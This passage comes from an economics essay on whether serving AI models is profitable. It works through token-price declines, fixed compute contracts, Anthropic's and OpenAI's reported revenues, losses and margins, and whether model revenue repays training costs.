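*A Techno-Economic Framework for Cost Modeling and Revenue Opportunities* (Gemmi, Polese and Melodia, 2026) examines how fast token prices can fall while a chip still pays for itself. In its example, a mobile network in Milan installs AI chips to process phone traffic and uses them to serve a language model when traffic is low. The industry calls this AI-RAN, after the radio access network that connects phones.

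The result depends on a ratio, k, that compares the fall in token prices with the gain in efficiency. If the price drops to a tenth in a year and each chip can process ten times as many tokens, k is 1 and revenue per chip-hour stays the same. If the price drops to a twentieth instead, k is 2 and revenue per chip-hour halves. After t years:

**revenue per chip-hour = starting revenue / k^t**

The table shows ten-year results for two versions of the network. The operator builds the small one for today's phone traffic and the large one for the traffic it expects in ten years, so the large one has many more chips free at first. The return is total income from the language model, minus electricity costs, divided by the extra cost of the AI chips.

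| k | Revenue per chip-hour each year | Small network breaks even | Return | Large network breaks even | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | After 2.0 years | 6.7 | After 2.4 years | 8.2 |
| 1.25 | Falls 20% | After 2.7 years | 2.4 | After 3.2 years | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | Falls 33% | After 4.5 years | About 1.3 | After 5.4 years | About 1.3 |
| 2 | Falls 50% | Never | 0.56 | Never | 0.51 |

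Prices can therefore fall somewhat faster than efficiency improves without ruining the investment. At k = 2, the operator recovers only about half of the extra cost, because revenue falls too quickly.

Several assumptions make these results optimistic. Gemmi and colleagues assume that the throughput of the same chips grows almost 13-fold a year, as smaller models match the capability of larger ones. They also assume that demand per user grows 16-fold a year, which soon fills the spare chips. The chips run for ten years, and electricity costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The language model's hardware cost includes only the difference in price between AI chips and ordinary network hardware, since the operator needs hardware to handle phone calls anyway.

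A company that bought chips only for inference would break even at a lower k. Under the study's assumptions, a chip initially processes about 3.1 million tokens an hour. At 88 cents per million, those tokens bring in $2.75, while electricity costs 7 cents. A $45,000 server that is always busy at that rate would break even over ten years at a k of about 1.6, ignoring interest. If it were busy half the time, the limit would be about 1.25. The break-even k therefore depends on the chip's initial earnings relative to its price, and a k of 2 has no special significance outside this example.

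A high k also does much less harm if it happens once than if it recurs every year. If OpenAI had no efficiency gains beyond those it reported with its July 2026 price cuts, k was about 0.9 for Terra and 3.5 for Luna. A lab with a high margin could survive one cut like Luna's, but not a series of them at the same pace.

### Contracts that fix the cost

The margin formula uses current costs, but a lab that has reserved chips for several years may pay more or less than the current rate. For example, a lab signs a three-year contract at $3 per chip-hour. Each chip processes 2.5 million tokens an hour, so serving costs $1.20 per million tokens. A year later, a rival rents identical chips at the new market rate and sets its price for a 40 percent gross margin, and the first lab has to match that price.

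| Market rent a year later | Rival's serving cost | Price per million tokens | First lab's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.80 | $0.72 | $1.20 | 0% |
| $3.00 | $1.20 | $2.00 | 40% |
| $4.50 | $1.80 | $3.00 | 60% |

The first lab's margin disappears if hardware gets cheaper and grows if hardware gets more expensive. If the price fell further, to $1, the lab would lose 50 cents per chip-hour but keep selling, because it would lose the full $3 if the chip sat idle. It also can't wait for a better price because, as Du points out, tokens can't be stored. Prices can therefore stay below an early buyer's full cost for as long as its contract lasts.

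Better software hurts early buyers less than cheaper hardware does, because they can often run it on the chips they already have. Improvements that only later buyers can get, such as lower rents or a new generation of chips, hurt them more.

Growth reduces the problem. If the first lab triples its capacity and serves the new tokens at the rival's cost of $0.72 per million, its average cost falls from $1.20 to $0.88. A lab that stops growing keeps its old cost until its contracts end.

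Anthropic has taken on a great deal of this risk. It has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it.

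Most of Anthropic's customers haven't made similar promises. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that in June 2026 customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which makes its revenue more secure but lowers its price per token. The company also warns in its prospectus that it may have to cut token prices.

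A minimum payment is less risky for a lab than a fixed hourly rate. If the rate follows the market, cheaper chips give the lab more capacity for the same money, although it then has to sell the extra tokens. Some contracts can also be ended early. inter.capital reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for chips under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice. This protects Anthropic if rents fall, but lets SpaceX take the chips back if rents rise.

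Buying computing capacity early has so far worked in Anthropic's favour. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but only 55 percent a year later. Anthropic attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to. If revenue fell, the same fixed costs would take up a larger share of it.

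The memory shortage of 2026 also favoured companies that already had chips. Matsuoka compares the cost of reading a petabyte of data from memory, the main bottleneck in generating tokens. A company that buys GB300s in 2026 pays about 17.4 cents, including the price of the chips, while one that has already paid off its H100s spends about 5.4 cents. The gap narrows to about twofold in 2027, when Nvidia's next generation of chips arrives, and then widens to threefold or more.

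This comparison excludes the original cost of the H100s, so it shows which company can hold out longer in a price war but not which made the better investment.

Matsuoka also estimates what share of its tokens a company must sell at premium prices to recover the cost of its chips, and considers 10 to 20 percent realistic. If premium prices hold up, companies that buy in 2026 need the largest share, 31 percent, because they pay the most for hardware. If premium prices fall along with those of cheap models and memory stays scarce, the worst years to buy are 2028 and 2029, when companies need 21 to 38 percent. Companies that buy in 2027 need only 8 to 11 percent in every scenario. The results depend on assumed future prices, but they illustrate that buying later isn't always safer.

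### Which companies need costs to fall faster?

For a lab, inference can pay even if serving costs don't fall faster than prices, and it may not pay even if they do. In the case where the margin drops to 52 percent, a lab that triples its volume earns 11 percent more gross profit. In the case where the margin rises to 76 percent, a lab that sells only 50 percent more tokens earns 19 percent less. The lab also has to pay for training out of its gross profit, so even a high and stable margin may not be enough.

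The condition doesn't really apply to a cloud company that rents out chips. It sells hours of chip time, and most of its cost is fixed on the day it buys the chips. Its rents have to stay high enough for long enough to recover that cost, as in the earlier example of a $40,000 chip. Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of its next purchase but reduces what it can charge for the chips it already owns. More efficient models also reduce the chip-hours needed per token, so the company relies on token use growing fast enough to make up the difference.

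A company that serves open-weight models has the least room to let its costs fall more slowly than prices, because competition keeps its margin thin. If it starts with a 10 percent margin and the price halves while its cost falls by only 40 percent, it loses 8 cents on every dollar of sales. Over several years, its serving cost has to fall about as fast as the price, though the savings can come from software as well as cheaper chips. Even then it may not make a profit, because 10 percent of a much lower price may no longer pay for its staff.

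## What do company accounts show about serving profits?

Anthropic's revenue overtook its spending on computing in early 2026, and the company made an operating profit in the second quarter. Its accounts don't separate the cost of serving from the cost of training, so they give only a lower limit on its gross margin. OpenAI still spends more than twice what it takes in, partly because so many people use ChatGPT for free.

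### Anthropic's revenue and computing costs

Anthropic's accounts became public on October 26, 2026, when it filed a Form S-1, which the SEC requires before a company sells shares to the public. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter figures. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, gives an expected price of $70 to $78 per share. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

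The table shows Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute and infrastructure. The figures come from Rijo, Sacra's *Anthropic*, Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) and Parekh's *AI* (2026). Several of the quarterly amounts are calculated from the totals, ratios and growth rates in those sources.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
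| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | $0.67 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | about $3.0 billion | $0.67–0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 |

Most of the improvement came in the first half of 2026. Revenue in the second quarter was almost 15 times as high as a year earlier, while spending on compute was four times as high. In the third quarter, the ratio of revenue to compute spending fell for the first time, because compute spending grew 78 percent and revenue grew 47 percent. Each additional dollar of compute spending came with $1.25 of additional revenue, down from $3.15 in the second quarter.

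### The third-quarter loss

Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.67 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a profit of $974 million in the second and a loss of $567 million in the third. The next table divides its expenses into compute, a charge for matching employees' charitable donations, and everything else, such as salaries and the cut that cloud companies take on sales. Any donation charges before the third quarter are in the last group. The percentages are shares of revenue.

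| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.39 billion (72%) | $5.56 billion (48%) | $9.86 billion (58%) |
| Donation matching | – | – | $2.0 billion (12%) |
| All other expenses | $3.01 billion (64%) | $5.03 billion (44%) | $5.66 billion (33%) |
| Operating result | −$1.67 billion (−35%) | $0.97 billion (8%) | −$0.57 billion (−3%) |

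Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to the non-cash donation charge and to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter.

The effect of the short-term compute is harder to measure. Anthropic says this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than what it buys under multi-year contracts, but the extra cost is only part of the $5.0 billion bill. To earn $2.08 per dollar of compute again, Anthropic would have had to spend $1.7 billion less. A premium of about 50 percent over long-term capacity would account for all of that. Such a premium is plausible, since Ornn estimates that one-month rent for Nvidia's B200 chip is 45 percent higher than the rate on a three-year contract and 85 percent higher than the rate on a five-year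 one. If Anthropic was already using some short-term compute in the second quarter, the premium explains less of the change.

Much of the short-term bill may have gone to SpaceX, which Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the contract runs until May 2029, but Anthropic may well count it as a short-term commitment because it has a 90-day notice period.

Expenses other than compute and the donation charge fell from 44 to 33 percent of revenue in one quarter, which almost exactly offset the rise in compute.

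Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out share-based pay and the donation charge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that this profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, while the adjusted margin fell from 19 to 15 percent. The 15 percent figure replaces the 11 percent that Mowshowitz cited from press reports before Anthropic filed its third-quarter accounts. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, puts the adjusted profit for the first nine months of the year at $4.1 billion.

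On October 27 Joey Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, estimated that Anthropic made 40 cents of operating profit on each additional dollar of revenue, which he considered as good as any business could hope for. His estimate was close to the change between the first and second quarters, when revenue rose by $6.8 billion and the operating result improved by $2.6 billion. Six days later, the amended filing showed that the operating result improved by only about 8 cents per additional dollar of revenue in the third quarter, even after adding back the donation charge.

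### Was the second quarter a high point?

Zitron (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, argues in the newsletter *Exit Liquidity* that Anthropic timed its share sale to follow the best quarter it will ever have. He accuses the company of misleading investors because, he says, its fixed costs will be far higher than its accounts show. He quotes the economist Paul Kedrosky, who expects Anthropic to need much more capital from now on.

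The original filing covered results only through the end of June, and some people accused Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing because Anthropic could hardly have prepared full accounts within 26 days of the quarter's end. Anthropic had also shown investors its third-quarter revenue by then, and it published the full results a week later, before the shares went on sale.

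Zitron's argument about Anthropic's future is stronger. Until now Anthropic has rented nearly all of its computing capacity, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of 2026. It now plans to buy some chips and install them in data centres that other companies operate. Tully estimates that chips and related equipment make up about 80 percent of the cost of a data centre.

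Buying chips affects cash well before it affects profit. If Anthropic buys $10 billion of chips and depreciates them over six years, it pays out $10 billion in the first year but records only $1.7 billion of that as an expense. Its free cash flow, the cash left after buying equipment, was $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026 and could turn negative while it still reports a healthy operating profit. Anthropic's profit will also start to depend on how long it assumes its chips will last, the assumption that Burry criticised in the cloud companies' accounts.

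Anthropic expects the new data centres to replace expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. If that works and demand holds up, the third quarter could be a temporary low, and the second quarter may not remain the high point. Operations still generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year and about $2.7 billion in the third quarter, despite the operating loss.

### How much did price cuts cost Anthropic?

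Anthropic reported that price reductions in new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This is rare direct evidence of how falling serving prices affect a lab, since most other figures come from list prices or intermediaries such as Vercel.

The $600 million lost to price cuts is 5.2 percent of second-quarter revenue. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, so higher usage and other factors must have added about $6 billion, ten times the amount lost.

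The average price reduction depends on which quarter's sales the $600 million applies to. Third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion at the old prices, so the cuts reduced it by 3.4 percent. Measured against the second quarter's smaller sales, the reduction is 5.2 percent. If prices fell at these rates every quarter, they would drop 13 to 19 percent in a year. That is similar to the 18 percent annual decline in Du's data on flagship models, but far slower than the fall in the price of a given level of ability.

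The effect on profit was proportionally larger, because a lower price doesn't reduce the cost of serving tokens the lab would have sold anyway. With another $600 million of revenue and the same expenses, Anthropic's adjusted margin would have been almost 18 percent instead of 15. That figure is based on customers using the same number of tokens at the higher price, although some probably used more because tokens were cheaper.

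The figure also reflects only part of the price cuts that Anthropic had made by the end of the quarter. Fable 5.1, which cut the price of cached input by 75 percent, came out on September 1, and Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, so the third quarter includes only 30 days of Fable 5.1 and nine days of Opus 5.5. The fourth quarter will show the full effect, along with part of the effect of the 20 percent cut that came with Fable 5.2 in November.

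Competition can also take revenue from Anthropic without any change in its prices. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reports that in May, Anthropic's models did 57 percent of the coding work for engineers at Rippling, a personnel software company, and OpenAI's did 16 percent. OpenAI's models have since overtaken Anthropic's there. Anthropic's $600 million doesn't include sales lost this way, and it may not include revenue lost when customers moved from Fable to a cheaper Claude model. Such moves can matter a great deal. Businesses on Ramp paid 41 percent less per token in early September than in March, a much larger fall than Anthropic's price cuts alone would produce.

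Mowshowitz suggests several reasons why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter that have little to do with price. Many users disliked three successive Opus models, some customers objected to how long Fable retains their data, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Usage may also drop over the summer.

### What is Anthropic's gross margin?

Anthropic reports a single amount for compute and infrastructure, and Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, notes that it includes the cost of training new models. To calculate a gross margin, we would need to know how much of the compute served customers. Sacra warns for the same reason that the ratio of revenue to compute doesn't establish a gross margin.

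The published totals don't show serving profits either. Anthropic's operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter make up the whole difference between its revenue and its operating loss, so they include compute along with its other expenses. There is no separate total for the direct cost of sales.

The accounts do set a lower limit on the margin from serving. If all of the compute had gone to serving customers, the margin after compute would have been 52 percent in the second quarter and 42 percent in the third. If some of it went to training, serving cost less and the margin was higher. The table shows the margin under different assumptions, leaving out smaller direct costs such as customer support.

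| Share of compute used for serving | Margin in Q2 2026 | Margin in Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 42% |
| 75% | 64% | 56% |
| 50% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 86% | 83% |

SemiAnalysis estimates Anthropic's inference margin at 85 percent, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. That would be true of the second quarter only if Anthropic used about 31 percent of its compute spending to serve customers.

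Another SemiAnalysis figure allows a rough check. The firm reports that Anthropic's inference revenue rose from about $16 million per megawatt of computing capacity last year to more than $60 million. One megawatt powers about 480 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so $60 million a year works out to about $14 an hour per chip. An 85 percent margin would require chips to cost no more than about $2.10 an hour. An efficient owner might get close to that, but it is far below 2026 market rents. At the $10 to $12 an hour that large customers reportedly paid SpaceX for Blackwell chips, the margin would be only 16 to 30 percent.

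Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips, which may cost it much less per unit of work, and most of its capacity comes from long-term contracts. It could therefore earn a very high margin on that capacity and a thin one on short-term rentals. The calculation can't show its average margin because it assumes that GB300s are typical of Anthropic's chips in both power use and revenue.

The rise in revenue per dollar of compute doesn't show that serving became more profitable either. In early 2025 Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute per dollar of revenue. If serving cost 30 cents of that, a margin of 70 percent, training and research cost the other $2.21. By the second quarter of 2026 total compute spending was 48 cents per dollar of revenue, so at the same serving margin, training and research would have cost 18 cents. Revenue per dollar of compute would have risen fivefold only because revenue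 grew faster than spending on training and research. That spending would still have grown, from about $0.8 billion a quarter to $2.1 billion.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI hasn't published accounts, but its audited results for 2025 leaked to Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors lists revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Microsoft received about half of that spending. Microsoft and SoftBank, both OpenAI investors, together provided about 9 percent of revenue.

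Press reports give several different figures for OpenAI's losses, because they cover different periods and stop at different lines of the income statement.

| Period | Measure | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Operating loss | $20.9 billion |
| 2025 | Net loss | $60.4 billion |
| Q3 2026 | Adjusted operating loss | $10.9 billion |
| Q3 2026 | Operating loss | $13.5 billion |

Most of the gap between the two figures for 2025 comes from the rising value of instruments that investors can convert into shares, which also caused Anthropic's large net losses. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives the operating loss for the third quarter of 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) gives the adjusted loss. The remaining $2.6 billion is probably mostly share-based pay.

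OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in that quarter and spent $2.35 for every dollar it took in, only slightly less than in 2025. Anthropic spent $1.03 for every dollar it took in. Their losses had been much closer relative to revenue in 2025, when OpenAI's operating loss was 160 percent of its revenue for the year and Anthropic's adjusted loss was 159 percent of its revenue for the first half.

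OpenAI may make money on its paying customers despite its large operating loss. Sevilla and colleagues estimate its gross margin at about 30 percent after counting the cost of serving free users, which they put at 40 to 50 percent of inference spending in 2025. If both estimates hold, and inference makes up nearly all of the direct cost, OpenAI spent about 70 cents on serving per dollar of revenue, including 28 to 35 cents on free users. Serving the paying customers then cost 35 to 42 cents, for a margin of 58 to 65 percent.

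That is within the range Anthropic's accounts allow. The two labs may therefore earn similar margins on the tokens they sell, and much of the difference in their results may come from free users, research and other expenses. However, the estimates for OpenAI are from 2025, and OpenAI has since cut its prices by more than Anthropic has.

### Companies that rent out chips

When Anthropic pays more for short-term compute, its suppliers earn more. Cloud companies and neoclouds such as CoreWeave can therefore do well in the same quarter that a lab's margin shrinks, so their profits are weak evidence of whether serving models is profitable.

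Operating profit leaves out one of the largest costs of a neocloud that borrows to buy chips. The neocloud records part of the cost of its chips as depreciation and part as interest, and operating profit is calculated before interest. A lab that rents chips records the rent as an operating expense, so its operating profit reflects the full cost of using them.

The earlier example of a $40,000 chip shows how much this matters. As before, the owner buys the chip with a five-year loan at 7 or 15 percent interest. Suppose the owner rents it out all year at $1.40 an hour and depreciates it over six years, as CoreWeave does.

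| Yearly amount | Loan at 7% | Loan at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Rent received | $12,260 | $12,260 |
| Electricity and building | −$3,150 | −$3,150 |
| Depreciation | −$6,670 | −$6,670 |
| Operating profit | $2,440 | $2,440 |
| Interest, averaged over the loan | −$1,760 | −$3,930 |
| Profit after interest | $680 | −$1,490 |

The operating profit is 20 percent of revenue in both cases, but the owner with the expensive loan loses money. Even the cheaper loan leaves the owner short of cash. Its repayments of about $9,760 a year, plus electricity and the building, come to $650 more than the rent brings in. The shortage lasts until the loan ends after five years, although the accounts show an operating profit every year and a profit after interest from the second year.

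It can also be hard to trace a lab's spending through its suppliers' accounts. In April 2026, CoreWeave announced a contract with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion. That July, Cape Fear Advisors searched CoreWeave's SEC filings and found no mention of Anthropic in any from 2026.

### How accounting choices change the margin

Sales through cloud marketplaces provided 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Lorica, or about $7.8 billion. If the cloud companies' cut averaged 20 percent and Anthropic subtracted it from revenue, as OpenAI does, its revenue for the half-year would fall from $16.3 billion to $14.7 billion. Its revenue per dollar of compute would fall from $1.82 to $1.65, but its operating loss would stay the same.

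The choice makes even more difference for OpenAI. In September 2026 several outlets reported its annualised revenue as $70 billion. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that the figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, and that OpenAI's usual method gives about $50 billion. Sacra estimates Anthropic's annualised revenue at $80 billion at the end of October, which is 60 percent more than OpenAI's $50 billion but only 14 percent more than $70 billion.

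Landymore reports that OpenAI calculates annualised revenue by adding its income from current subscriptions to a forecast of a year's usage, based on recent data. A change in how much customers use the models can therefore change the total before OpenAI has received much of the money.

The example below shows how much these choices can change an invented lab's gross margin. Its customers spend $100 million, half of it through a cloud company that keeps 20 percent of those sales, or $10 million. The lab spends $30 million serving paying customers, $10 million serving free users and $25 million on training. Each row adds one change to the row above.

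| Accounting treatment | Revenue | Direct costs | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cost of serving paying customers is a direct cost | $100 million | $30 million | 70% |
| Free users also count as a direct cost | $100 million | $40 million | 60% |
| The lab subtracts the cloud company's cut from revenue | $90 million | $40 million | 56% |
| Training also counts as a direct cost | $90 million | $65 million | 28% |

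The lab has $25 million left after these expenses in every row, so its business is no better or worse under any of the methods. But an analyst who compared one lab's 70 percent with another's 28 percent would conclude that the first served models much more efficiently.

Which costs to subtract depends on the purpose. The first row comes closest to showing whether the lab makes money on a token it sells, although it ignores the cloud company's cut, which the lab pays on each marketplace sale. Subtracting that cut, but not the costs of free users and training, gives a margin of 67 percent, which is the best measure of what the lab gains from selling more tokens to the same mix of customers. The cost of free users belongs in the calculation if the lab needs them to find subscribers or to sell advertising. The lab has to pay for training out of what remains, whichever line of the accounts it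 is on.

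## Can profits from serving repay the cost of training?

A lab can have a healthy gross margin and still lose money, because each model has to earn back its development cost before customers switch to a better or cheaper one. GPT-5 probably hadn't done so when OpenAI replaced it. Anthropic's income in 2026 has probably repaid what it spent on training in 2025, but the company keeps spending more on new models.

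### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a lab can lose money every year even when "every model is profitable," as The Decoder quotes him. He gave an example in August 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast by John Collison of the payments company Stripe. A lab spends $100 million in 2023 on a model that brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion on a successor, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, while the lab spends $10 billion on the next one. The lab loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025.

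Amodei left the cost of serving out of this example to keep it simple. With that cost included, a model repays its training if:

**lifetime revenue × gross margin ≥ training cost**

If a model's revenue is twice its training cost, the gross margin has to be at least 50 percent to repay that cost. At the 30 percent that Sevilla and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, the first model would earn only $60 million on $200 million of revenue, which is less than the $100 million it cost to train. Amodei gave a more favourable example on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, in which a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve, and brings in $4 billion, leaving $2 billion. He described these numbers as illustrative and didn't present them as Anthropic's own.

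### Three generations of models

The table applies a 60 percent gross margin to Amodei's first example. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Gross profit from the model on sale | Training the next model | Result for the year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 (model A) | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 120 (model A) | 1,000 (model B) | −880 | −980 |
| 3 | 1,200 (model B) | 10,000 (model C) | −8,800 | −9,780 |

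Models A and B have earned $220 million more than they cost to train, but the lab has also spent $10 billion on a model that has not yet brought in any revenue. The lab's finances now depend on its results in the fourth year.

| Fourth year | Gross profit from model C | Training the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost grows tenfold again | 12,000 | 100,000 | −88,000 |
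| Training cost stops growing | 12,000 | 10,000 | +2,000 |
| The same, but a rival replaces C after six months | 6,000 | 10,000 | −4,000 |
| The same, but C sells no better than B | 1,200 | 10,000 | −8,800 |

If training costs level off and C sells well, the lab finally makes a profit, though it needs about four more years like this one to recover its earlier losses. If C sells no better than B, the lab loses 40 times as much on C as it made on A and B together. Amodei acknowledged this risk to Collison, saying that if models stopped improving, a lab might be left with one very expensive model and no return on it, and the business would return to its earlier size.

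Profits on past models are weak evidence that the next one will be profitable, because most of the money invested is always in the newest model. In *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, Dubach questions whether each model will keep earning twice its cost as training gets more expensive.

### How long does a model sell?

Customers usually leave a model gradually. If its gross profit halves at regular intervals, the total it will ever earn is:

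**total gross profit = starting gross profit per month × half-life in months / ln 2**

Suppose model C initially earns $1 billion a month. If those earnings have a half-life of a year, they total $17.3 billion, well above the model's $10 billion training cost. The total falls to $8.7 billion with a half-life of six months, and to $4 billion with a half-life of twelve weeks. The model needs a half-life of about seven months to break even.

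PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months, and that switching costs keep customers longer than that. The twelve-week half-life that Zhang and colleagues found on OpenRouter is probably too pessimistic here, because it describes a model's share of revenue, which can fall while its revenue holds steady in a growing market.

If a lab replaces a model with its own successor, the customers stay, but their payments then have to cover the rest of the old model's training cost as well as the new one's.

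### Did GPT-5 repay its development?

Sevilla and colleagues tested Amodei's argument on GPT-5, which OpenAI launched on August 7, 2025, and replaced with GPT-5.2 on December 11. OpenAI's finances aren't broken down by model, so they counted everything the company sold in those four months, including subscriptions and older models. The table uses the more detailed figures from their notes.

| Item | $ billion |
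|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Inference, including free users | −4.3 |
| Gross profit | 1.8 |
| Staff who run and support the models | −1.2 |
| Sales and marketing | −0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | −0.2 |
| Result before research and development | −0.1 |

They estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on computing and $4.6 billion on staff. They counted as GPT-5's share the roughly $5 billion spent between the release of OpenAI's earlier model o3 in April and GPT-5's launch. GPT-5's gross profit covered little more than a third of that. At the same rate, the model would have needed almost a year on sale to cover the full amount.

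GPT-5 would have needed a gross margin of 82 percent to break even, but the 90 percent confidence interval for the margin runs from 25 to 45 percent. Leaving out the cost of free users would raise the gross profit to $3.5–4 billion, which is still too little to break even.

The $5 billion is much less certain. It leaves out work on earlier reasoning models that helped OpenAI build GPT-5, but includes research that will also help later models. If only a third of it should be attributed to GPT-5, the model broke even on gross profit. Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, since a model can attract customers and funding for its successors.

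In March 2026, Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate of inference costs, lowered their estimate of marketing costs and extended their analysis to GPT-5.2. By then, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had together earned about $4 billion in gross profit, against development costs of more than $7 billion. The researchers thought three more months might close the gap, which would have required gross profit of about $1 billion a month, compared with $700 million in February.

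### Has Anthropic done better?

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, on revenue of $4.5 billion. That implies a gross profit of $1.8 billion, less than half the cost of training. But Amodei compares one year's training cost with the next year's income, and Anthropic's revenue has since grown enormously.

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion and, according to Sacra, spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure. That leaves $14.4 billion, 3.5 times the 2025 training bill, even though the $18.8 billion already includes training for future models.

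Salaries and other expenses, excluding the charge for matching employees' donations, used $13.7 billion of that difference. That leaves $0.7 billion, plus whatever part of the compute bill went to training new models. If training took at least $3.4 billion, or 18 percent of compute, Anthropic has earned back its 2025 training bill after all other expenses. It probably has, because labs usually spend a much larger share of their compute on training.

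This supports Amodei's argument, but only for one year, when sales grew exceptionally fast. Some of the 2026 revenue came from models that Anthropic was still training that year, and the $4.1 billion doesn't include researchers' pay. A proper test would need figures for each model, which Anthropic doesn't publish. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) calls on the SEC to ask the company for more detail about its operations.

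OpenAI looks slower to recover its costs. At a 30 percent gross margin and its recent revenue of about $10 billion a quarter, it would take five quarters to repay the $15 billion it spent on research and development in 2025.

### When would the whole company make money?

Amodei told the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, that labs can become profitable once training costs stop growing so fast. In his example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on serving. Serving brings in $150 billion, so the lab makes $50 billion before staff and other expenses.

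If *x* is training's share of compute and *m* is the gross margin, then each dollar of compute brings in (1 − *x*) / (1 − *m*) dollars of revenue. This is more than a dollar whenever *x* is smaller than *m*:

**a lab covers its compute if training's share of compute < gross margin**

| | Training's share of compute | Gross margin | Revenue minus compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's example | 50% | 67% | +$50 billion |
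| OpenAI, 2025 | 49% | 33% | −$4.0 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | −$2.3 billion |

The last two rows use estimates collected by Epoch AI and by Sevilla and colleagues. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between training and serving in 2025, as in Amodei's example, but its margin was only half as high. Anthropic has met the condition since early 2026, when its revenue rose above its spending on compute.

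A lab has to order its compute a year or two before it knows how much customers will use. If customers use only $30 billion of the $50 billion in compute set aside for serving in Amodei's example, revenue drops to $90 billion and the lab loses $10 billion, although its researchers get the spare chips. If customers need $70 billion, the lab makes a profit of $110 billion but has less compute for research. Amodei therefore thinks a profit may only mean that a lab underestimated demand. Fortune (2026) reports his warning that a lab that overestimates demand could go bankrupt, for example if it bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and took in $800 billion.

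Amodei gives two reasons why training costs should level off. First, raising the training budget from $50 billion to $70 billion gives a lab 1.4 times as much computing power, which improves the model only slightly, so the extra $20 billion may be better spent elsewhere. Second, computing power is growing about threefold a year, which the economy can't keep up with. Training costs show little sign of levelling off yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that the largest labs' planned infrastructure costs far more than their current profits.

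Patel objected that a lab has high margins only while its model is better than the alternatives. If it stopped training, he said, it would make a profit for two months and then lose its margin. Amodei answered that AI will probably end up like cloud computing, with three or four large companies that all make money. He referred to Cournot competition, a model in which a few companies decide how much to produce and the price stays above cost, unlike in the Bertrand price war described earlier. For identical companies with identical products:

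**gross margin = 1 / (number of companies × elasticity of total demand)**

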